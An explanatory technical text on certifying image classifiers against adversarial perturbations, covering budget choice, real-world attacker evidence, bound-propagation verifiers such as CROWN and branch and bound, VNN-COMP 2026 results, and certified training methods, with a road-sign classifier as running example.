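They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof, but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the images made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the budget was wrong for the task because it allowed changes that altered how people labeled the images.

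Robust training made this kind of error more common. Among the program's successful images at 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people's new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did.

These budgets are much larger than the ones used for photographs, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, offer some evidence that MNIST is not a special case. They asked three people and the AI model GPT-4 to label the attacked versions of the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack at 8/255. They judged that 727 of these, about 7% of the whole test set, no longer clearly showed their original class. For 39% of those 727, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The study is small and the three people were members of the research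 team, so the exact share is uncertain.

Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower limit on expected accuracy against any attacker within the budget, but their proof assumes that no allowed change alters an image's true class. Measuring the distance between existing photographs cannot verify this assumption. CIFAR-10 images of different classes are far apart, yet Bartoldson and colleagues found images between them that people assign to another class.

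A better measure of distance would help, but nobody should expect a perfect one. A perfect measure would always rank images of the same class as closer than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled one. An engineer can instead test a proposed budget as they did, by showing people the most damaging alterations it allows. If people label the altered images differently, the budget is too large for those images.

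### Which images and which errors

Mangal and colleagues distinguish certifying a test set before release from certifying each image as the system receives it. The two support different claims. A certified accuracy of 58% applies to a crop drawn at random from the same source as the test set. An attacker who can choose which sign to attack, and when, will pick from the other 42%. Gilmer and colleagues describe the extreme case, the "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and waits for an image that the classifier already gets wrong.

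A system that certifies images during use may receive one that someone has already altered. The certificate still works if the attacker kept to the budget. If the received image lies within ε of the original, a certificate of radius ε around the received image also covers the original, so both get the same answer. If the attacker exceeded the budget, the certificate may cover a wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues stress that the certificate can't be used to tell which of these has happened. They also advise keeping certificates away from untrusted users, since an attacker who knows the certified radius can avoid searching within it. An attacker within the budget may still be able to alter a crop so that certification fails, so the car needs a safe response to an uncertified sign.

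The usual robustness statement counts every change of answer as a failure, but a specification can be narrower. If the only dangerous error for a "speed limit 30" sign is a higher limit, a verifier has to check only the margins against the higher limits instead of all 42. Some crops that fail the full test would pass the narrower one.

Which errors are dangerous depends on how the rest of the car uses the classifier's output. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from leading brands and found that three keep a sign in memory until the car has passed it. These cars still held a sign in memory at least a minute after the researchers had shown it for one second and taken it away. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it,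 whereas planting a false sign takes only one success. If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five independent moments, it hides a sign about 3% of the time and plants one about 97% of the time. The specification for a car with this kind of memory should therefore be stricter about false signs than about missed ones. A guarantee for the road-sign classifier cannot cover hidden signs anyway, because the classifier receives no crop when the detector finds no sign.

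### The dispute over small changes

By 2018, well over fifty papers on defences had assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. That year, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes unnoticeable, and found none. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. Spammers build images from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car.

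Gilmer and colleagues also showed that such a defence may offer little protection outside its budget. At the time, nobody had broken Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network within its ℓ∞ budget. But the network's accuracy fell to 0% when Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background around each digit, by as much as they liked. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six tries.

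They also object that robust training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose it lowers the road-sign classifier's ordinary accuracy by 3 points and raises its accuracy under attack by 60 points. If a share p of images come from attackers and all errors are equally bad, robust training reduces total harm only when 60p > 3(1 − p), or when p is above about 5%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for one published defence, with a threshold of 7.1%. For road signs, the real share seems far below 5%, though errors under attack may do more harm than ordinary ones, which would lower the threshold.

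Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with part of this and included a separate view in the paper. Goodfellow argued that the number of errors matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other networks. Errors from small perturbations often meet all three conditions.

Mangal and colleagues replied to the broader criticism in 2023. They accept that real attackers have other options, but defend robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement, because a classifier that must withstand every alteration that preserves an image's content must also withstand the tiny ones. They also argue that the same tools apply to other kinds of change. For example, researchers can describe a rotation by its angle and set a limit on that angle. Finally, a proof needs a precisely defined set, and nobody can precisely define "looks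 the same to a person". Using a second network to judge similarity would not help, because an attacker could fool both networks at once.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Mangal and colleagues make a good case that a classifier is defective if it fails on small changes, provided the budget is small enough to preserve the image's class. Gilmer and colleagues make a good case that withstanding those changes gives little protection against someone who can use a bag or a sticker. The unresolved disagreement is about whether this minimum robustness is worth the loss of accuracy, which depends partly on what attackers do.

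### What real attackers do

Most of the evidence comes from phishing, where criminals imitate company websites to steal passwords and have a daily reason to evade image classifiers. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran several detectors on about 451,000 real phishing sites. For each of four detectors that rely mainly on logos, they examined 1,000 sites that it had missed. Depending on the detector, 35% to 76% of these sites had visible differences, such as a missing or outdated logo, a new colour, or "FACEBOOK" in capitals. The rest had logos that looked much like the real ones. Some of those scored just below the detector's threshold, and Ji and colleagues think a few may be deliberate adversarial examples but could not confirm it.

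Earlier work also found few real attacks that used adversarial examples. Apruzzese (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from them. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) studied pages that had evaded a working phishing detector. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review, describes research that found small traces of adversarial inputs to a deployed phishing detector, none of them made with a published attack. But it also includes a case in which people trained a substitute for an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint and designed adversarial examples against it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real cases, mostly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS. Some of the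 attacks would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted, and academics had carried out others without malice.

The evidence on road signs comes from researchers' tests rather than criminal attacks. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that specially printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions. Wang and colleagues ran broader tests, with more mixed results. They reproduced three published sticker attacks meant to hide a sign, designed each against two publicly available networks, and drove four cars past the altered signs three times per set-up. Across 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, the attack failed every time in 28 and succeeded every time in two. The papers that introduced the three attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against networks the attacker could not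 inspect.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs may be a major reason for the low success rate. Their results make this explanation hard to accept in full, because both successful attacks were against the stop-sign function of a car with such a memory, while the one car without it resisted all six attacks. The tests also took place at 5 mph in sunshine, with stickers that weren't designed for these particular cars. They show that published stickers rarely work on an unfamiliar car, but they don't establish that the cars are hard to fool.

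Overall, the record supports Gilmer and colleagues' description of attackers, who mostly make visible changes because these are easy and effective. But attacks that leave a sign looking normal may be missing from the record because nobody noticed or reported them. The 2018 argument also relied partly on subtle attacks taking effort and expertise, which is less true now that an AI agent can attack a published defence for a few dollars. For a road-sign classifier, a small-change certificate is easier to justify as protection against noise and subtle tampering than as a defence against vandals.

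### A specification for the road-sign classifier

Suppose the manufacturer finds that camera noise and image compression change the stored values by at most two grey levels, and that people shown the most damaging changes of that size still read the signs correctly. A complete specification could then look like this.

| Choice | Decision |
|---|---|
| Function | The whole program from the stored 32×32 crop to one of 43 classes, including any rescaling of values |
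| Source of changes | Camera noise, compression, or a person who tampers slightly with the stored crop |
| Perturbation set | Every crop in which each of the 3,072 values differs from the given crop by at most 2/255 and stays between 0 and 1 |
| Test images | 1,000 crops drawn at random from recordings on the roads where the car will drive, without those that people cannot read; the manufacturer reports how many it removed |
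| Images in use | Every crop the classifier receives; the car treats a sign without a certificate as unread |
| Errors | On test images, any answer other than the true class; in use, any change of answer within the set |

In symbols, a test crop x with true class y passes if

f(x′) = y for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 2/255 and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1, for i = 1, …, 3,072.

The 580 crops in the earlier example that were classified correctly and certified at 8/255 would all pass, because the smaller set lies inside the larger one. A supplier offering an ℓ2 certificate instead would need a radius of at least 55.4 × 2/255, or about 0.43, to cover the same changes. A sticker, a tilted sign or a raindrop on the lens falls outside the set, so the manufacturer would need a separate specification for each.

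## Proving that a finished network is stable

To certify a road-sign crop, a verifier has to prove that all 42 margins stay above zero across the whole perturbation set. Most verifiers do this by bound propagation, which works through the network layer by layer to compute limits on its output.

A toy network is enough to show how the main methods work. It has two inputs, x₁ between 0.3 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.5, which amounts to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 around the image (0.5, 0.3). Its only margin is

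ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.15.

At the image itself, the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.45. A proof must show that the margin stays positive everywhere in the box.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method gives every number in the network a lowest and a highest possible value. An affine layer computes weighted sums plus constants. If each input xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lowest value of a sum uses lᵢ where the weight is positive and uᵢ where it is negative:

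lowest value of Σ wᵢxᵢ + b = Σ wᵢlᵢ (over positive wᵢ) + Σ wᵢuᵢ (over negative wᵢ) + b.

Swapping lᵢ and uᵢ gives the highest value. A ReLU turns the range from l to u into the range from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

In the example, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.4 and 1.2, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.6. The ReLUs turn these ranges into 0.4 to 1.2 and 0 to 0.6. The margin is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.15 = −0.35. Because this lower bound is negative, it does not prove that the classification is stable.

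This bound is too pessimistic because its two worst cases cannot happen together. The sum equals 0.4 only at (0.3, 0.1), and the difference equals 0.6 only at (0.7, 0.1). Interval arithmetic ignores that both terms use the same x₁, and in a deep network this makes the bounds looser from layer to layer. But the method takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, so it is fast enough to use during training.

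### Straight lines around each ReLU

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. It begins with limits l and u on the input z of each ReLU. If l is at least zero, the ReLU passes z on unchanged, and if u is at most zero, it outputs zero. Only an unstable ReLU, whose input can have either sign, needs an approximation:

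αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph between l and u. The verifier then works backwards from the margin to the pixels. It replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the ReLU raises the margin and with its upper line if the ReLU reduces it, so the result never exceeds the true margin. The final result is a linear function of the pixels, and the formula for linear classifiers gives its lowest value exactly.

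In the example, the first ReLU is always on. The second is unstable, with l = −0.2 and u = 0.6, so its upper line is 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15. The margin is therefore at least

(x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.30.

This function equals 0.35 at the image. Its weights add up to 2, so a budget of 0.2 can lower it by 0.4, to −0.05. That is still too low to prove stability, but it is much closer than −0.35.

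The computation CROWN requires grows as m²n³ for a network with m layers of n neurons. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. They found certified radii by repeating the calculation with larger and smaller perturbation budgets. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average ℓ∞ radius was just 0.00169, even though they checked each image against only one randomly chosen rival class. That is less than half a grey level, so a typical certificate covered no change to an image stored in whole grey levels.

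Zhang and colleagues set the lower slope α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which keeps the line as close as possible to the ReLU overall. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024), which applies these methods to electricity grids, states the result as

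true minimum ≥ the maximum over α of the minimum over x of f(x; α),

where f is CROWN's linear lower bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any moment without losing soundness.

If the margin were ReLU(x₁ − x₂), its true minimum in the box would be 0. The original rule sets the slope of the ReLU's lower line to 1, which gives a lower bound of −0.2. Optimisation changes the slope to 0, which gives the exact minimum. Optimisation doesn't improve the bound in the main example, because the unstable ReLU reduces the margin there, so the bound uses only the ReLU's upper line, which has no adjustable slope.

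### Splitting into cases

The verifier can handle the toy network easily by treating the two signs of x₁ − x₂ separately. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU outputs x₁ − x₂ and the margin simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.15, which is at least 0.05. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the second ReLU outputs zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.15, which is at least 0.25. Every point in the box belongs to one of these cases, which proves that the margin never falls below 0.05.

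| Method | Lowest margin it guarantees at budget 0.2 | Certified radius around (0.5, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.35 | 0.112 |
| CROWN | −0.05 | 0.183 |
| One split | 0.05 | 0.225 |

The last radius is also exact, because the margin reaches zero at (0.5, 0.075). All three rows describe the same network, and a buyer who saw only the interval result would think it half as robust as it is.

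Branch and bound applies the same idea to large networks:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set.
2. If the bound is positive, stop with a proof. If an attack finds an image in the set with a negative margin, stop with a counterexample.
3. Otherwise choose an unstable ReLU and create two cases, one with its input at or above zero and one with its input at or below zero.
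4. Bound each case, drop those with a positive bound, and keep splitting the rest.

Once every ReLU in a case is fixed, the network is linear there and a solver can find the exact minimum. The method is therefore complete, at least in exact arithmetic. With k unstable ReLUs there could be 2^k cases, so the running time depends largely on how early the bounds become positive.

Each split also adds a condition that the verifier can use to tighten the bound. In the case x₁ ≤ x₂, the bound of 0.25 came from the corner (0.3, 0.1), which lies outside that case. β-CROWN avoids this by adding β(x₁ − x₂) to the margin, where β is at least zero. Because x₁ − x₂ is never positive in this case, the added term cannot raise the margin, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1 the expression becomes 2x₁ − 0.15, which is at least 0.45, the true minimum for the case. The verifier optimises β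 by gradient ascent, as it does the slopes, and a graphics processor can bound many cases at once.

### Exact solvers and the worst case

Older exact verifiers hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer solver handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU, with input z and output a, gets a switch δ that is either 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

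Setting δ = 0 forces the output a to zero, and setting δ = 1 forces it to equal z. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to the upper line that CROWN uses and the limits a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. So a mixed-integer solver also relaxes the problem and then splits it into cases, but it uses general-purpose methods.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical case analysis with arithmetic. The best-known one for neural networks is Reluplex, which dates from 2017. Zhang and colleagues note that Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest adversarial change for a network with five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons.

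Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that could always decide quickly whether a counterexample exists would therefore also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. For one benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, the proposer converts logical formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables into ReLU networks. Each network has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of the variables makes its formula true, so verifying the network also solves the formula.

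Verifiers have still become much faster in practice. Three tools in the same competition solved all 186 problems on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Reluplex had taken hours on networks of that size. Verification time also depends heavily on how a network is trained. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a mixed-integer verifier was fast on networks trained to have tight bounds and much slower on normally trained ones.

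### The convex relaxation barrier

Splitting takes a lot of computation. Better approximations could replace it, but Salman and colleagues showed that there is a limit to how tight the bounds from one large family of methods can be. These methods enclose each nonlinear function separately in a convex region. For an unstable ReLU, the tightest such region is a triangle bounded above by CROWN's upper line and below by the ReLU itself. Salman and colleagues proved that several "dual" methods, which look quite different from one another, cannot give a better bound than these tightest regions do.

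They then computed that best possible bound for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The bound was only slightly better than one from an existing fast method. The smallest adversarial changes PGD found were still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest changes the bound could rule out. PGD missing smaller changes may explain part of that gap, but the bounds also fell well short where a mixed-integer solver gave the exact answer.

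The toy network has the same problem. Its triangle bound is exactly −0.05, so no choice of slopes will ever prove it robust.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the ceiling while still treating one neuron at a time, by considering the neuron's separate inputs and not just their weighted sum. In the example, the inequality

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.05

holds at all four corners of the box, and therefore everywhere in it, because the ReLU is convex. It gives a margin of at least 1.5x₂ − 0.10, which is at least 0.05, so it proves robustness without any split. On standard test networks, the paper's fast algorithm proved more than the best possible triangle-based method could. There is a limit to this approach too, because finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is as hard as the original problem.

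Other researchers have asked whether choosing a better network could make simple bounds sufficient. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020) that for any continuous function there is a ReLU network that approximates it and whose interval bounds are nearly exact. The proof does not give a way to find such a network by training, and the network may need to be enormous. Baader, Müller and colleagues showed in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2024) that no ReLU network can compute even the larger of two numbers in a way that makes triangle bounds fully exact on every box. Since a classifier compares scores, it seems unlikely that developers can avoid splitting altogether by designing better networks.

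### The 2026 verification competition

The best public comparison of verifiers is VNN-COMP, an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest round, whose results the organisers presented in Lisbon in July. They ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks, so a perfect score was 2,400.

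| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN combines the optimised slopes and split constraints described above with extra constraints that tighten the bounds, and uses a mixed-integer solver on smaller networks. It had also come first a year earlier, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools. The 2026 ranking has thirteen.

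Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. Surprisingly, it came within 3% of a verifier that several universities have developed over many years, and it received no penalties. Building a competitive verifier no longer takes a large specialist team, though Wehbe and Bak were specialists themselves.

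SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of splitting, since some benchmarks leave out images that plain CROWN can already verify. On a malware-classification benchmark without this filtering, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and the winner proved 121.

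### Results on images

Five of the benchmarks concern image classifiers of familiar kinds. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Tasks and time limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200, 100 s each | 127 | 33 | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200, 100 s each | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
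| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18, about 20 min each | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200, 100 s each | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45, 480 s each | 0 | 36 | 80.0% |

"Solved" tasks include both proofs of robustness and counterexamples, so the two rows at 80% represent very different results. Most of the solved CIFAR-100 tasks are proofs, whereas all of the solved traffic-sign tasks are counterexamples, which show that the network can be fooled. No tool proved robustness in any traffic-sign case.

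The traffic-sign benchmark is the closest to the running example because its networks classify the same German signs. The networks are binarised, meaning that most of their weights are limited to +1 or −1 to save memory and energy. The two best classify over 95% of unaltered German signs correctly. The budgets are 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, apparently in grey levels. α,β-CROWN found 34 of its 36 counterexamples in under six seconds each, so proofs are missing mostly because the networks are unstable, not because the verifiers are too weak. A manufacturer with a network like these would have to replace it before a better verifier could help.

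α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 tasks, which looks like a great success for a network of that size, but the tasks vary widely in difficulty, from altering a single pixel to altering all of them slightly. It proved 15 in under 30 seconds each, while the other three took between 17 and 19 minutes each. Only one other tool proved any of those three. The slow tasks are probably the ones that alter many pixels.

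These percentages measure how many of a selected set of hard cases the verifiers solved. They are not certified accuracies, and they are weak evidence of how robust a network is on ordinary images. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the proposers removed the images that plain CROWN could prove robust and kept only a small share with known adversarial examples. For the vision transformers, they removed the images that were easy to prove robust and every image that a strong attack could break.

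### When a tool reports a proof

On the vision transformers, a tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, often in about one second each, while the next best tool proved 123 (61.5%). This could be a real advance, but ACT came tenth overall, solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 tasks and received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Under the scoring rules, a false proof would be caught only if another tool found a counterexample, and the benchmark's proposers had already removed every image for which they could find one. They warn that the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers. Until somebody checks ACT's proofs independently, 61.5% is the safer figure.

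SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that such answers are unsound. It still received the full 100 points on two benchmarks, with 79 supposed proofs between them. Its answers there happened to agree with those of sound tools, but a buyer could not tell from the points table alone that SobolBox had not proved them.

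α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a benchmark built with hidden counterexamples to expose faulty verifiers. Since no tool produced a valid counterexample for that task, the likely fault was a counterexample that failed the organisers' check (which has its own rules for rounding errors), and not a false proof. Ladner and colleagues name stricter tests of soundness among their ideas for future rounds. In the longer term they want verifiers to output a written proof for each property, which a separate and simpler program could then check.

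### Reading "unknown" and "timeout"

"Unknown" usually means that an incomplete method finished without a proof, as the interval method did on the toy network even though that network is robust. "Timeout" means that the verifier ran out of time, and a longer run might have produced a proof or a counterexample. Neither outcome counts towards certified accuracy.

A comparison between networks can be meaningless if the verifier times out on many images. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. All six were trained with methods that make certification easier. Two of them, for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 2/255, differ mainly in width.

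| Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The last column counts every timeout as robust, along with the certified images. The narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wider network could still be more robust. The wider network's 1,433 timeouts alone took about 400 hours of computing. A supplier who reports certified accuracy should therefore also state the time limit, the hardware and the number of timeouts. Without these, nobody can reproduce the figure or tell whether a low one is due to a weak network or too short a time limit.

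### From benchmark networks to deployed ones

For changes to every pixel, the competition's evidence is strongest for networks of a few million parameters and images of at most about 64×64 pixels. Its vision transformers are much smaller than commercial ones. They have two or three layers and less than a thousandth as many parameters as ViT-Base, a common full-size version with about 86 million. They classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the proposers replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 transformer tasks undecided at a budget of just 1/255.

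A road-sign classifier is easier to verify than most, because verifiers can handle 32×32 crops and a network with a few million parameters. With a limit of 100 seconds per crop, a test set of 1,000 crops would take at most 28 hours on one machine. The manufacturer could then report how many crops the verifier proved stable at 2/255, how many it proved unstable and how many it could not decide.

The other half of the specification requires a certificate for every crop the car receives on the road, which is much harder to provide this way. On TinyImageNet, Vibecheck's proofs took between about 11 and 39 seconds each on a data-centre graphics card, too long to finish before the car passes the sign. CROWN without splitting is faster, but it may certify almost nothing on a network that wasn't trained for certification.

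## Building networks that are easier to certify

How much a verifier can prove depends heavily on how engineers train the network. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network that classified 72.41% of test images correctly under AutoAttack at 2/255. A verifier with 1,000 seconds per image proved none of the first ten images robust. A second network with the same layers, trained for certification, classified 68.39% correctly under attack and had a certified accuracy of 65.08%.

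The toy network from the previous section shows how two equally robust networks can differ so much. Its margin is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.15. A rewritten network with the margin

ReLU(2x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − 0.15

gives the same output for all pixel values from 0 to 1, so every attack has the same effect on both. But interval bounds over the same box guarantee a margin of at least −0.35 for the original and −0.15 for the rewritten version. Adversarial training has no reason to prefer the second.

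Engineers can make a network easier to certify by training it with a loss that includes bounds on how its outputs can vary under small input changes, which is called certified training. They can also build every layer so that its output cannot change by more than its input does.

### Training on the interval bound

The usual training loss depends only on the margins of the correct class. If those margins are m₁, m₂ and so on, one for each rival class, the loss is

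log(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …).

Certified training with intervals replaces each margin with its interval lower bound over the perturbation set. The toy network has one margin, so its losses are easy to compare.

| Margin used in the loss | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the image itself | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| At the worst point in the box | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Interval bound, original network | −0.35 | 0.88 |
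| Interval bound, rewritten network | −0.15 | 0.77 |

No attack can push the loss above 0.67, and the interval loss is always at least 0.67. Only the interval loss differs between the two networks, so only training on that loss favours weights with tight bounds.

Starting at the full budget usually goes wrong. Intervals widen from layer to layer, and in an untrained network they can become so wide that the quickest way to lower the loss is to ignore the image. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the schedule that Gowal and colleagues introduced to avoid this:

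1. Train briefly on the ordinary loss, if that helps.
2. Raise ε slowly from zero to its final value, originally over hundreds of passes through the training images.
3. During the same period, lower κ from 1 to 0 in the combined loss κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × interval loss.

Shi and colleagues later shortened the schedule, partly by choosing starting weights that make the intervals grow at a steady rate through the layers.

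### Why looser bounds train better

Training on CROWN's bounds usually works worse than training on intervals, even though CROWN's bounds are usually much tighter. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović and colleagues found that a bound's continuity and sensitivity matter as well as its tightness. A bound is continuous if it does not jump when the weights change slightly, and its sensitivity is how strongly it responds to such changes.

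CROWN's original rule for the lower line around a ReLU, for example, gives a discontinuous bound. If the input ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, the line has a slope of 1 and its lowest value is −0.2. If a tiny weight change reduces the upper limit to 0.199, the slope becomes 0 and the lowest value jumps to 0. Such jumps disrupt gradient descent, which relies on small steps having predictable effects. The interval lower bound is 0 in both cases.

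Tight bounds are difficult to repair because improving one of their properties often makes another worse, as Jovanović and colleagues found. Training with a bound also changes the network so that the bound fits it better. A bound that is loose on an ordinary network may therefore be fairly tight on a network trained with it.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Pure interval training tends to restrict the weights more than robustness requires, which lowers ordinary accuracy. Most newer methods therefore combine an attack, which underestimates the worst-case loss, with interval bounds, which overestimate it.

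SABR first runs a PGD attack and then computes interval bounds only over a small box around the point that the attack found. MTL-IBP adds the two losses with a weight α between 0 and 1:

(1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss.

Neither result is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value during training does not prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still valid because they come from a sound verifier that engineers run after training.

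Two 2026 methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network that the new network partly imitates. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-Dist, which trains the new network to match the teacher's internal values just before the final layer. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, uses the teacher's output probabilities instead. It replaces the attack term in MTL-IBP's loss with one that measures the difference between the new network's probabilities on an attacked image and the teacher's on the unaltered image.

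The attack term in MTL-IBP keeps falling however large the margin grows, whereas matching the teacher's probabilities gives the margin a finite target. For example, if the teacher gives "speed limit 30" a probability of 0.8 and "speed limit 80" a probability of 0.1, the target margin between them is log 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes training smoother, though they did not isolate that effect.

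The next table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent, using figures that Melis and colleagues collected. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
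| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / **65.08** | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / **28.19** |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / **40.39** | 25.69 / 18.18 |

The newer methods are clearly better at the two small budgets. At 8/255, AD-CERT certifies only 56 more of the 10,000 test images than plain interval training, although its ordinary accuracy is five points higher. SortNet does much better at that budget. It is the only method in the table that does not use ReLU networks, and it limits how fast the network's output can change.

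### How much of the progress is tuning

Earlier results for interval-only training were much worse than those in the table. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained the main methods with the same schedule and verifier and with carefully chosen settings. Almost all of them beat their published results, and the advantage of the newer ones shrank considerably. The table's figures for intervals only, SABR and MTL-IBP come from that benchmark.

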